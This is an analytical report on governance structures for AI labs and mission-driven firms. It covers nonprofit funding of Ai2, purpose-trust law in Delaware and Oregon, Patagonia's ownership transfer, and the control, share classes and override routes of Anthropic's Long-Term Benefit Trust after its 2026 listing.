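
Nvidia is paying for the other half, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Its largest customers are a handful of companies that could design their own chips and buy fewer of Nvidia's. Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, argues that Nvidia supports open models to keep power from concentrating among those few customers. Ai2 wants open models for its own reasons, but their interests would conflict if Ai2's research suggested that the world should train fewer large models, because Nvidia sells the chips for training them.

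Google's support is more closely tied to a product. In November 2026 it gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud computing credits, to turn NeuralGCM, Google's own weather model, into an open tool for projecting climate change. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Ai2 will also release the model's training code. The public benefits from that, but Google chose the subject, and about a quarter of the gift is computing credits rather than cash.

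The illustrative clause works badly for such funders. If Nvidia's money gave it substantial influence over Ai2, Nvidia would be a covered person, and its interest in its own business would be banned because it is a major supplier. A nonprofit would have to exempt its funders or turn down some of its largest gifts. A more workable rule would let funders give but bar their employees from the board, and would require the laboratory to publish every condition attached to the money.

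An endowment would remove most of this dependence. To spend $100 million a year by drawing 5% of its endowment, Ai2 would need $2 billion, about two-thirds of what the Fund for Science and Technology holds. That is a lot to ask of a donor, but it is possible, unlike an endowment large enough to cover spending on OpenAI's scale.

### Useful work away from the frontier

Ai2's leaders think a laboratory can be worth having without matching OpenAI's spending. Peter Clark, its interim chief executive, argued on Ai2's website in May 2026 that a nonprofit can keep working on long-term problems that commercial incentives neglect, and that open models allow a deeper scientific understanding of how such systems work. Lambert compares Ai2's best work to infrastructure. When a laboratory publishes its whole training process, other researchers can change one step and see the effect, which they can't do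 with a model that a company keeps secret. He recalls visiting a leading university where many graduate students were building on Olmo.

Small laboratories can influence the large ones too. In 2024 Lambert and his colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, and frontier companies now rely on the same approach. Ai2 also continued its work after the departures of 2026. On 30 November it began a week of open releases, and the next day it published DR Tulu 2, a research agent with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small enough for a university to study.

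Clark goes further and claims that Ai2's projects prove a laboratory can be open "and still operate at the frontier". Lambert says that Ai2's models were obviously far from the frontier, even compared with others of similar size, and that fully open methods for the later stages of training are falling further behind. His account is more convincing because he helped build the models and otherwise praised Ai2 in the same piece.

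Modest models are enough for some purposes, such as Ai2's work mapping forests or helping cancer researchers. But a laboratory that doesn't build the most dangerous systems has no decision to make about releasing them. Its disinterested board therefore has no say in the decisions that an anti-extraction clause is meant to protect, which are still made by companies with shareholders.

LawZero hopes to affect those decisions from outside, which makes large models harder to avoid. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He intends to prove the method on small models first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale. Donors are unlikely to have enough money. If an AI company pays, its shareholders will have a say in how much the guardrail may slow the company down.

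## Patagonia and the law of purpose trusts

A company that needs investors' money can keep its shareholders and still put the controlling votes in a purpose trust, which has no named beneficiaries. Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing maker, used one in 2022 when its founding family gave the company away. Founders in Germany and Denmark often use a foundation instead. Most American courts would long have refused to enforce such a trust, and their reasons still explain where these trusts are weak.

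### Why courts refused trusts without beneficiaries

Under the common law, a trust must have a beneficiary so that somebody can take a bad trustee to court. Charitable trusts have been exempt since 1601, because a public official can sue on the public's behalf. But *The Oregon Stewardship Trust* (Gary, 2025) explains that courts read "charitable" narrowly. Money to buy sweets for every child in a school on the last day of term, though kind, is not charitable, so no official would protect it.

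Judges also worried that they could not tell whether a trustee was obeying an instruction as vague as "worthy purposes". They applied the rule against perpetuities too, a limit on how long the dead can tie up property, which usually allowed a trust to last for the lifetime of somebody already living plus 21 years. A purpose has no lifetime, so a trust to pursue one could exceed that limit by running for ever.

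Many courts therefore declared these trusts void. Others treated them as "honorary", which meant a willing trustee could tend the grave or feed the dog, but nobody could make him do it. If he didn't, the property went back to the founder's estate. An honorary trust would be useless for Millbrook because its trustees could ignore the villages. Only Ana's heirs could complain, and they would get the controlling share back and could sell it.

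### What the statutes changed

The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, made purpose trusts enforceable by a person the founder names or a court appoints. Its drafters still had graves and benevolent gifts in mind, according to Gary, and they kept two limits that worry business owners. The trust ends after a fixed number of years, 21 in the model text and in the Pennsylvania Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*. A court may also take away any property it thinks the purpose does not need. Under a similar rule for animals, a court cut the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog to $2 million.

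Delaware dropped both limits. Its statute accepts any purpose "that is not impossible of attainment", and the trust can last indefinitely. The statute provides for an enforcer but leaves most other arrangements to whoever writes the trust document. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls under the same body of law.

Oregon law specifies more of the structure. *House Bill 2598* (2019), which Gary drafted, created a "stewardship trust" specifically for businesses. The trustee, often a bank's trust company, legally owns the shares. A committee of at least three people, called protectors in some trust documents, decides how to vote the shares, and the trustee normally has to follow its directions. One or more enforcers can sue if the trustee or the committee breaks the trust's terms. Nobody may hold more than one of these roles.

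The table compares this law with the current Delaware text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Delaware last amended its statute in 2025, according to Northern Trust. A trust document can change many of these rules.

| | Delaware purpose trust | Oregon stewardship trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue over a breach | The enforcer; the document may give one person the exclusive right | The enforcers |
| Who appoints the enforcer | The document, or else a court | The document, or else a court |
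| Who may remove the enforcer | A court, if someone with a particular interest in the purpose asks | The committee, with or without cause |
| Who may amend the trust out of court | Every serving enforcer must consent or not object | All committee members and all enforcers must agree |
| Separate people for each role | Not required | Required |
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited if the document provides for it |

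Both states limit who can sue. In Delaware, other people can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to appoint or replace an enforcer only if they have an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest". A village that depends on Millbrook's cheap filter would probably qualify, but someone who only cares about clean water would not. The trust document can remove even the village's right to ask.

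Committee members can get around Oregon's unanimity requirement by removing people who object. Suppose Millbrook has a committee of five and two enforcers, and a rival wants to buy the company. Four committee members want to end the trust and sell, but the fifth member and one enforcer object. The four can vote out the fifth member, dismiss the enforcer, and then end the trust unanimously with the remaining enforcer. The committee has to notify the enforcers first, so the objector has a short time to go to court and argue that her colleagues are breaching their duties. The statute lets a founder take away the committee's power to dismiss enforcers, and a careful founder would do so.

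The document should also name a charity to receive the voting share if the trust ends, and bar the committee's members from receiving it, because the recipient could sell the share to the rival.

### Patagonia's transfer

Yvon Chouinard, a climber who began by making his own equipment, founded Patagonia in 1973. In *Earth is now our only shareholder*, Chouinard (2022) told customers that he had considered selling the company and donating the money, but could not be sure a buyer would keep its values or its staff. He thought a stock-market listing would have been a "disaster".

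The family that owned Patagonia gave away all of its stock. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, which make up 2% of the total. The other 98%, which are nonvoting, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental work. Fortune (2022) valued the nonvoting shares at around $3 billion. The trust approves Patagonia's board members and any change to the company's charter, which includes a promise to give 1% of sales to environmental groups.

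The trust's stock also carries a small right to money, unlike the share that Millbrook's trustees hold. The next table shows how one year's profit moves through the structure, using Patagonia's sales in the 2025 financial year as reported by SGB Media. The profit figure is an assumption based on Ámbito's *Odiaba ser rico y donó su empresa de u$s3.000 millones*, which put annual profit near $100 million when sales were about $1 billion.

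| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales | $1.47 billion |
| Gift of 1% of sales | $14.7 million |
| Profit after that gift and all other costs (assumed) | $100 million |
| Kept in the business (assumed) | $30 million |
| Dividend to the Holdfast Collective | $68.6 million |
| Dividend to the Patagonia Purpose Trust | $1.4 million |
| Dividend to the Chouinard family | $0 |

The result is realistic, because Patagonia paid Holdfast $180 million, or roughly $60 million to $70 million a year, between late 2022 and its 2025 report. Holdfast has committed more than $142 million to environmental projects, according to Fortune (2025).

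The $30 million kept in the business is the most discretionary figure. Patagonia's directors set it, and the trust chooses the directors. Holdfast owns nearly all of the company's economic value but has no vote on the amount. If the directors kept the whole $100 million to open new shops, Holdfast would receive nothing that year.

### How tax rules shaped the split

American gift tax can take up to 40% of a very large gift. Since 2015 the law has exempted gifts to social welfare organisations with 501(c)(4) status, such as Holdfast, but not gifts to noncharitable purpose trusts. If the company was worth $3 billion, the trust's 2% was worth about $60 million and the tax on it was at most $24 million. Putting the whole company into the trust could have cost the family close to $1.2 billion in tax, so they had a strong reason to give the trust all of the votes but little of the company's value.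 By giving the shares away, they also avoided the capital gains tax that a sale would have triggered.

Holdfast is a 501(c)(4) organisation, so unlike a charity it may support candidates for office. Its donors, however, cannot deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The family could have received a deduction by giving to a charitable foundation, but federal law generally limits how much of a business a private foundation can own. Patagonia's structure suits conservation, but a family with other aims could use it to keep control of a large company and fund political campaigns from the profits, while paying little tax on the transfer.

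### The family's control

Fortune (2022) objected that Patagonia's slogan that Earth was its only shareholder was too flattering, because the family kept strong control and gave away only the profits. The Chouinards elect and oversee the trust's leaders, sit on Patagonia's board and guide Holdfast's giving, while employees received no votes. Chouinard's announcement named Patagonia's directors, including the marine biologist Ayana Elizabeth Johnson and the chair, Charles Conn, but not the people who run the trust. According to Fortune, family members and their closest advisers were to oversee it. Fifty by Fifty (2022), a group that promotes employee ownership, expected the family to serve as trustees and keep the existing board.

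TRT World's *Patagonia founder gives away apparel company to save Earth* reported that the family no longer gets any money from the company. The Chouinards own no shares, so they cannot gain from dividends or a higher share price, and the proceeds of any sale would go to Holdfast and the trust. This blocks the largest ways to profit from control. The announcement does not mention a limit on directors' fees, a ban on contracts with relatives' businesses or a rule about jobs after leaving office. Other law covers part of this gap, since trustees must hand over unauthorised profits and the federal tax on excess benefits applies to insiders at a 501(c)(4).

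Someone still has to enforce those rules, and the announcement does not name an enforcer. Holdfast could sue Patagonia's directors as a shareholder, but the family guides Holdfast too. If the directors tripled their fees, Holdfast would bear 98% of the cost, and the people deciding whether to object might be the directors' relatives. Nothing suggests the Chouinards want to do this, and they could have sold the company and kept the money. The structure will depend less on the family's character if they give some of these positions to outsiders before a new generation takes over.

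### Patagonia since 2022

In November 2025 the company published its first full report on its ownership and giving. Patagonia (2025) noted that a private company had never had to produce one. Emissions had risen by 2% in the last financial year, largely because new bags used more carbon-intensive materials. Ryan Gellert, the chief executive, wrote that "Patagonia is a paradox" because everything it makes uses up natural resources.

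The trust's purpose does not resolve that paradox. Patagonia is "in business to save our home planet", and a trustee could honestly favor selling more bags, because the profits pay for conservation, or fewer, because making them does damage. An enforcer would struggle to prove a breach either way, so the old judges' complaint about vague purposes still applies, even though the statutes have made the trusts valid.

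Holdfast has kept giving, and in April 2026 it renewed a $1.55 million grant to help farmers near Patagonia's headquarters switch to organic methods (Rodale Institute, 2026). In September Patagonia sued the Trump administration for cutting Bears Ears National Monument, a protected area in Utah, by 91%. Gellert (2026) called the cut illegal in *We're Suing to Protect Public Lands*. The lawsuit is weak evidence that the trust changed anything, even though directors of a listed company might have worried about shareholders' reaction to a fight with the government. Patagonia had also sued over an earlier cut to Bears Ears in 2017, when the family still owned the company. A serious takeover offer, or a quarrel between the family and the managers, would be a better test.

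Eddie Smith, who owns the boat builder Grady-White, took inspiration from Patagonia's transfer when he pledged his company's future profits to charity, according to The New York Times' *Sell the Company for $400 Million* (2026).

### Organically Grown Company

The Chouinards could afford to give their shares away, but the owners of Organically Grown Company, an Oregon produce distributor with about 200 employees, needed to be paid for theirs. Its founders were approaching retirement, and the company was finding it harder to buy back shares from people who left. The owners also feared that an outside buyer would abandon the company's support for organic farming.

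In 2018 the company set up a purpose trust to buy out its shareholders and eventually hold all the ownership rights. Its lawyers chose Delaware because Oregon's law at the time had the limits described above. Gary wrote the new Oregon statute after learning of the case. RSF Social Finance, a lender to social enterprises, provided $10 million for the buyout and another $1 million to run the business. Other investors lined up to buy non-voting stock. They would receive dividends but could not expect to profit from a sale of the company. RSF's Jasper van Brakel says in The Purpose Foundation's *Steward-ownership* (2019) that "they will never see an exit".

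Van Brakel gives figures for a similar arrangement at Equal Exchange, a fair-trade cooperative. It aims to pay investors 5% a year, never pays more than 8%, and had raised over $16 million. If the cooperative were sold, investors would get back only what they had put in and the rest would go to another fair-trade organisation, so they have no financial reason to push for a sale.

Capped dividends suit a food business with steady customers. An AI developer that loses money cannot pay them, and its investors accept a high risk of failure because they hope for a very large gain. A 5% dividend on OpenAI's $122 billion funding round would cost $6.1 billion a year. A loan also creates pressure, because Organically Grown has to repay the $10 million regardless of what its trustees think is best for farmers. The people who praised the model in 2019 had helped create it or were promoting it, and the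 trust was less than a year old.

### A publicly chosen committee for an AI company

A purpose trust could also hold control of an AI company on the public's behalf. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) raises this idea, though it mostly argues against publishing the most dangerous future models for anyone to use. Supporters of open release say that it spreads control over AI, so the paper also discusses safer ways to spread control. One is for a perpetual purpose trust to hold a golden share, a nominal share that can outvote all the others. The trust would be governed by a committee, either chosen by lottery as a representative sample of the public or elected by stakeholders.

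A lottery has an advantage over Patagonia's arrangement, because no founder or investor picks the people in control. An election is riskier, because if employees count as stakeholders, many of the voters will own the company's stock. Even with a lottery, an anti-extraction clause is still needed, since a company could offer a committee member who earns an ordinary salary a consultancy worth ten times as much.

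The proposal is one sentence in the paper and leaves most of the design open. Shareholders normally elect directors and vote on mergers and charter changes, but not on product launches. A committee that considered a model unsafe could replace the board, but the model might be released before the new directors took office. The charter would therefore have to require the committee's consent before the company released certain models.

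Committee members would also need expert staff, or they would be as poorly informed as OpenAI's board was in 2023. Seger and colleagues suggest a variation for oversight boards that might help here, in which a body chosen by lottery elects the board from a set of nominees. State governors, for example, could choose the nominees.

Finding a suitable enforcer is harder. Under Delaware's default rule, ordinary citizens have only a general public interest in the trust's purpose, so the public that the committee represents could not ask a court to replace a negligent enforcer. If the company's lawyers write the trust document, they can also name a friendly enforcer and give that person the sole right to sue. A better document would name two organisations with no ties to the company, such as a consumer group and a scientific society, and let either sue alone. The committee could not dismiss them,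 and no amendment could pass without the consent of both. They would also need a purpose precise enough to enforce. "Ensure that AI benefits humanity" would give them almost nothing to prove in court, but a ban on releasing any model that has failed a named independent test would give them a specific breach to prove.

A golden share without a right to dividends brings in no money, so the trust needs another source of income. Suppose 30 committee members earn $150,000 each, 40 technical staff cost $500,000 each, and the enforcers receive $5.5 million, for a total of $30 million a year. If the company pays this annually, its executives can weaken the committee by cutting the budget. If the trust instead holds 2% of the stock, as Patagonia's does, its stake in a $1 trillion company is worth $20 billion. A safety delay that lowered the company's value by 5% would cost the trust $1 billion, which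 brings back the conflict of interest the design was meant to avoid.

An endowment avoids both problems. If the trust drew 5% a year, it would need $600 million in diversified funds, or 0.06% of the company's value. Investors would be a bigger obstacle than the cost, because few would pay full price for shares that a randomly chosen committee could outvote. A founder could create the golden share most easily before raising outside money, when nobody else's consent is needed.

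## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and founders' share

Anthropic's founders planned for outside control early. In 2021, according to Anthropic, they wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for the company's first major funding round. The committee was due to elect its first director in 2023. By then the company had turned it into the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a Delaware purpose trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

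The founders' special share is much newer. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* recounts that Anthropic sent its listing plans to regulators confidentially on 1 June 2026 and published them on 26 October. In Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer compares the successive drafts and reports that the first left control with the trust and gave the founders nothing extra. A later draft added the founders' share, with 50.1% of the general votes. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the founders had never had extra voting power and wanted it partly to resist pressure from outside shareholders.

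When trading began on 19 November, Anthropic therefore had two centres of control, and only the trust was free of a financial stake.

### Why Anthropic wanted disinterested trustees

In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic noted that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock. All of this pushes directors to put stockholders' finances first. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by negotiating prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and no bargaining power. The usual arrangement serves outsiders worse the more harm a company can do to them, and Anthropic expected AI to affect outsiders more than any earlier technology had.

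Public benefit status lets directors weigh those effects but does not hold them accountable to anyone for doing so. The trust was supposed to add that accountability. People with no financial interest in the company would choose most of the directors, who would then have a reason to care what those people thought.

Anthropic did not expect the trust to interfere often. It argued that safety and commercial success usually go together, because safety research needs the most capable models and sales pay for them. The trustees would focus on extreme events rather than ordinary business, for example by making sure executives had reason to test for catastrophic risks before rushing a model to market. The company called the arrangement an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to others.

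### The trustees

The trust has seats for five voting trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, and the heads of two global health charities and of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so neither investors nor founders vote on them.

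In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who drafted the trust, compare its trustees to the directors of a nonprofit hospital, who also choose one another. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The lawyers present the one-year term as a way for trustees to reassess one another frequently. But it also lets three trustees who find a fourth too troublesome wait a few months and decline to re-elect her.

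Anthropic has said that the arrangements prevent trustees from having any financial interest in the company. The restrictions described publicly in 2023 do not cover trustees' relatives, shares in Anthropic's rivals or suppliers, or jobs after leaving office, all of which the illustrative clause above covers. The descriptions also omit the trustees' pay and who sets it. The trust agreement may well be stricter, but the published terms would allow a trustee to own shares in Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers use and bought Anthropic stock alongside the public offering.

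The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions, but this is much weaker than the power to approve them. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release, whereas the powers Anthropic has described would let its trustees do little more than object and then replace directors.

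### From one share to four directors

The trust's power comes from a single Class T share. Class T stock at first carried the right to elect one of five directors, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The board has since grown to seven directors, and the trust elects four of them, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

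Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, had given the trust's appointees a majority on the board, well before the September 2027 deadline. But the business ethicist Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elected a majority.

Vacancies are one reason for that caution. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by a forum writer who goes by loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty on 7 October, just before the listing. Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, held the other three. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, held two more board seats, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected, held the last.

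The board then had three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere. Under the charter the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so he would have decided an evenly split vote that week on whether to delay a model. The trustees could restore their majority by filling the empty seat, but until they did, they had given up much of their power.

The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. A spokesperson confirmed this in TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds the same limit in the prospectus. To remove him, the trustees would have to persuade their four directors. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with four others, who could outvote the remaining three.

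OpenAI's board had more direct power in 2023 than Anthropic's trust has, yet its decision to fire Sam Altman was soon reversed. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that something similar could happen at Anthropic. The risk has probably grown since then, because Anthropic's employees now own stock they can sell on an exchange.

### The five share classes

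Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table combines descriptions from NDTV Profit and the blogger thezvi.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full economic rights |
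| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon; the Public Benefit Fund | None in general, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors; generally nothing else | None |

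Anthropic's Class N stock keeps votes away from Amazon and Google, and it becomes Class A stock when its owner transfers it to an unaffiliated buyer. Each company held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic plans to spend $110 billion on Amazon's cloud computing and $111 billion on Google's. A computing supplier can still put pressure on a company without having any votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023.

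### An ordinary resolution

After the offering, each of Anthropic's seven founders has about 1.6% of the total vote through their own Class A stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together they have about 11%, and the Class F share brings them to 61%. If a pension fund proposed that Anthropic publish a yearly report on its lobbying and the founders opposed it, the proposal would fail by 61% to 39% even if every other stockholder voted for it.

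Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority directs all of it. If four founders oppose the report and three support it, the four cast 50.1% of the vote through the Class F share and 6.4% through their own stock. The report fails by 56.5% to 43.5%, although the four own only about 13% of the Class A stock.

Once a founder has left, the remaining six can split three to three. In that case, according to Legal 500, the Class F share's votes are divided in the same proportions as everyone else's. The other stockholders therefore decide the outcome. If Class A holders favor the report by 60% to 40%, the Class F share adds 30.1 points in favor and 20 against, and the report passes with 60% of the total.

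These general votes also fill the three board seats that the trust does not control. Investors used to elect one director separately, but the founders can now decide all three elections.

### Overriding the trust

The 2023 design offered three ways to change the trust or its powers, according to Morley and colleagues.

| Who had to agree | Limits |
|---|---|
| The trustees and the stockholders | None described |
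| The trustees and Anthropic's board | Only until the trust could elect a majority of directors |
| A supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees | The supermajority grew as the trust gained power |

The second route closed when the trust gained its majority. The third lets stockholders overrule the trustees, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Anthropic said that such a new structure needed a way out in case it worked badly. The threshold was meant to rise over time to reflect growing experience with the trust and the higher stakes of more powerful AI. Neither the company nor its lawyers published the percentages in 2023.

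By October 2026 the charter gave no one the power to remove the trust against its will. loops found that converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes. Any such power therefore had to come from the trust agreement, which was not public.

The listing then changed who could realistically use that power. Based on the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust without public investors.

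The shift could be large if, hypothetically, dissolving the trust took 75% of the general vote. Before the offering, the founders had no special share and owned roughly a quarter of the Class A stock. The other holders would have fallen just short of the threshold without them, and the founders would have needed nearly two-thirds of the other holders' votes. After the offering, the founders start with 61% and would need another 14 points, or just over a third of the remaining votes. If the threshold were 85%, they would need about three-fifths of the remaining votes. Outside investors have only 39% of the vote, so they could not reach either threshold alone.

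The calculation assumes that the Class F share counts in full, and it leaves out Class E, which gives employees votes on special matters. According to thezvi, employees receive Class E almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. An engineer who has pledged $8 million of her $10 million in shares has far more of these votes than a colleague who has pledged nothing. This makes the override less worrying, because the employees with the most say over the trust have agreed to keep less of the money, though the engineer still has $2 million of her own at stake.

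Giving the founders a veto over the override has some merit, because investors who resented the trust's caution might otherwise vote it out when its caution mattered most. But the veto protects the trust only while most of the founders support it. If the founders and the trustees disagreed about a risky model, the founders would be best placed to remove the trustees, and they would also have the largest personal fortunes at stake.

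Stockholders can also sue the trustees. The trust agreement lets the company, or groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, enforce its terms. No outside body represents the public. Anthropic's board would hesitate to sue the trustees who elected most of its members, and long-standing stockholders have little reason to object if the trustees are too passive about safety. A lawsuit is more likely to come from investors who think the trustees have sacrificed too much profit.

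### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' control has no expiry date but depends on their staying. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the Class F share ends once most of the founders have left, and Anthropic then moves to a staggered board, on which only some directors come up for election each year. The Class E shares end at the same time.

Until then, each founder's departure leaves control with fewer people. If "most" means four of the seven, the share remains in force with five or four founders left, and in either case three of them can direct 50.1% of the vote.

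After the Class F share ends, Class A holders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, and staggered elections will stop a new investor from replacing all three at once. The trust will keep its majority, so thezvi expects it to run Anthropic eventually. But he thinks this will come too late to matter much, because Anthropic expects the most important decisions about AI to arise well before enough founders have gone.

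### Who can still turn control into money

The trustees come closest to meeting the standard of an anti-extraction clause. They receive no dividends, own no stock in Anthropic and cannot gain from a release. The Class T stock carried a very small claim on money in 2023, according to the lawyers, but it now carries none. The published terms still leave the gaps described above, mainly fees, relatives, shares in other companies and later jobs.

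The directors they elect, by contrast, can hold Anthropic shares. Hastings has 9,410 restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that a company delivers over time. They were worth about $780,000 at the $83 offering price, a trivial sum for a founder of Netflix. But a donor-advised fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. Such a fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives the money irrevocably but can suggest how the charity spends it. If the fund bought the full amount, a 5% fall in the share price would cost it $15 million, none of it Hastings' own money. Liddell proposed to buy about $3 million of stock, on which a 5% fall would cost him $150,000.

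These stakes are small beside the founders', and many investors would find it odd if directors owned nothing. The stakes still weaken the design, because the trustees only choose the directors, and the directors vote on Anthropic's major decisions. In 2023 Anthropic itself listed payment in stock among the things that push directors towards stockholders' interests.

Almost every route to profit is open to the founders. They own stock, receive options and more stock as pay, and direct the vote on any merger that comes before stockholders. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, or 1.4% of the average founder's holding, for roughly $280 million. The Class F share restricts them in one way, because only continuing founders have a say in it. A founder who leaves the company loses that influence.

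Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because the trust can elect a majority of the board. Such companies may go without some of the usual safeguards, including a pay committee of independent directors. If Anthropic used that exemption, executives could help set one another's pay. The trust's directors could refuse to allow it, so whether executives could profit this way depends on how attentive those directors are.

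Other senior officers have no share in the founders' vote but do have large financial stakes. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, holds about 9.5 million shares, nearly all as options. They would be worth up to $788 million at the offering price, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options.

An anti-extraction clause would not normally cover ordinary employees, although they too can overturn a board's decision, as OpenAI's did. Anthropic's terms let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. The founders and the largest holders wait up to a year, although some early sales are possible. An employee with $5 million of stock could sell $500,000 at once but would remain exposed to price changes on the other $4.5 million. A long safety delay during those months would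 cost thousands of people money just before they could sell.

### The founders' giving pledge

Anthropic's leaders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to an AI-generated summary printed above The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The table applies that pledge to Dario Amodei, who held about 237.3 million shares after the offering, counting options and restricted stock units as full shares.

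| | Shares | Value at the $83 offering price | Value at the $111.50 first trade | Loss from a 5% fall at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any gift | 237.3 million | $19.7 billion | $26.5 billion | $985 million |
| After giving away 80% | 47.5 million | $3.9 billion | $5.3 billion | $197 million |

The gift would remove four-fifths of his financial reason to avoid a delay. He would still stand to lose $197 million, almost eight times what the director with $500 million of stock stood to lose in the earlier example. It is hard to know whether a person with $3.9 billion cares much about losing 5% of it, but the same doubt applies to a person with $19.7 billion.

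A public pledge does not by itself bind the person who makes it. American courts sometimes enforce a promise of a future gift, usually when a particular charity has relied on it, for instance by starting construction. The summary of the founders' pledge names no charity that could sue and no deadline for giving. An anti-extraction clause could fix both problems by requiring the founders to transfer the shares irrevocably before they gain voting control.

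Donor-advised funds already own about 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei votes under proxies the funds cannot revoke. The shares were worth $384 million at the offering price. If they came from him, they are a real and irreversible gift, but they amount to about 2% of the stock he votes. The arrangement also unhelpfully separates the money from the votes, since Amodei keeps the voting power over shares that the charity owns.

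After giving shares to a charity, a founder may still care about their price for the charity's sake, as at the OpenAI Foundation, unless the charity soon sells them.

The Class F share makes it easier for the founders to keep their promise. In most technology companies with unequal voting, a founder loses votes as she sells or donates stock. At Anthropic, the founders keep 50.1% of the general vote however little stock they own. They could give away all their stock and still control that vote, and they would then be much more like Millbrook's trustees.

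On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure and that the money raised had strengthened its resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company can afford a pause more easily than before. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sales added about $105 billion. Purchases and leases worth $69.8 billion fall due within twelve months, so it could meet payments at that rate for more than three years. This removes one excuse for hurrying but doesn't change what the founders personally lose by waiting.

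### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic is also giving stock to charity directly. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, the prospectus assigns 5% of the company's shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The stake would be worth about $55 billion at the offering price, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion based on shares outstanding. The fund holds Class N stock, so it has no general vote.

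This is a much smaller share than the OpenAI Foundation's 26%, but the arrangement is neater because Anthropic has put the charitable money in one body and the power over the board in another. If a delay cut the company's value by 5%, the fund would lose almost $3 billion, but the trustees would not have to replace that money or cancel any grants. The separation works only if different people run the two bodies.

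### Is the trust too weak?

According to thezvi, the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its choice of directors supports this view, since Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have run or managed very large companies and none made his career in AI safety. They may be good at noticing when executives mislead them, which OpenAI's old board found difficult. But to judge evidence about a dangerous model, they would have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers or on experts the trustees supply.

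A defender could answer that the trust can be useful without acting often, because executives who know that four directors could turn against them may behave more carefully. Such influence would leave hardly any public trace, so the lack of open conflict is equally consistent with a trust that works quietly and one that does nothing. At OpenAI, the chair of the safety committee has testified that the committee twice asked for a model to be delayed. Similar testimony from an Anthropic trustee would be better evidence of the trust's influence than any description of its powers.

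### Do investors have too little say?

Fried and Reiter make nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic takes billions from people who want a profit and then lets self-appointed guardians decide how much of that profit to give up. When they published their paper in May 2026, investors still elected their own director and the founders had no special share. Their objection has become stronger since. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warned buyers that the trust's and founders' interests may differ from theirs, and that the structure could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or remove directors.

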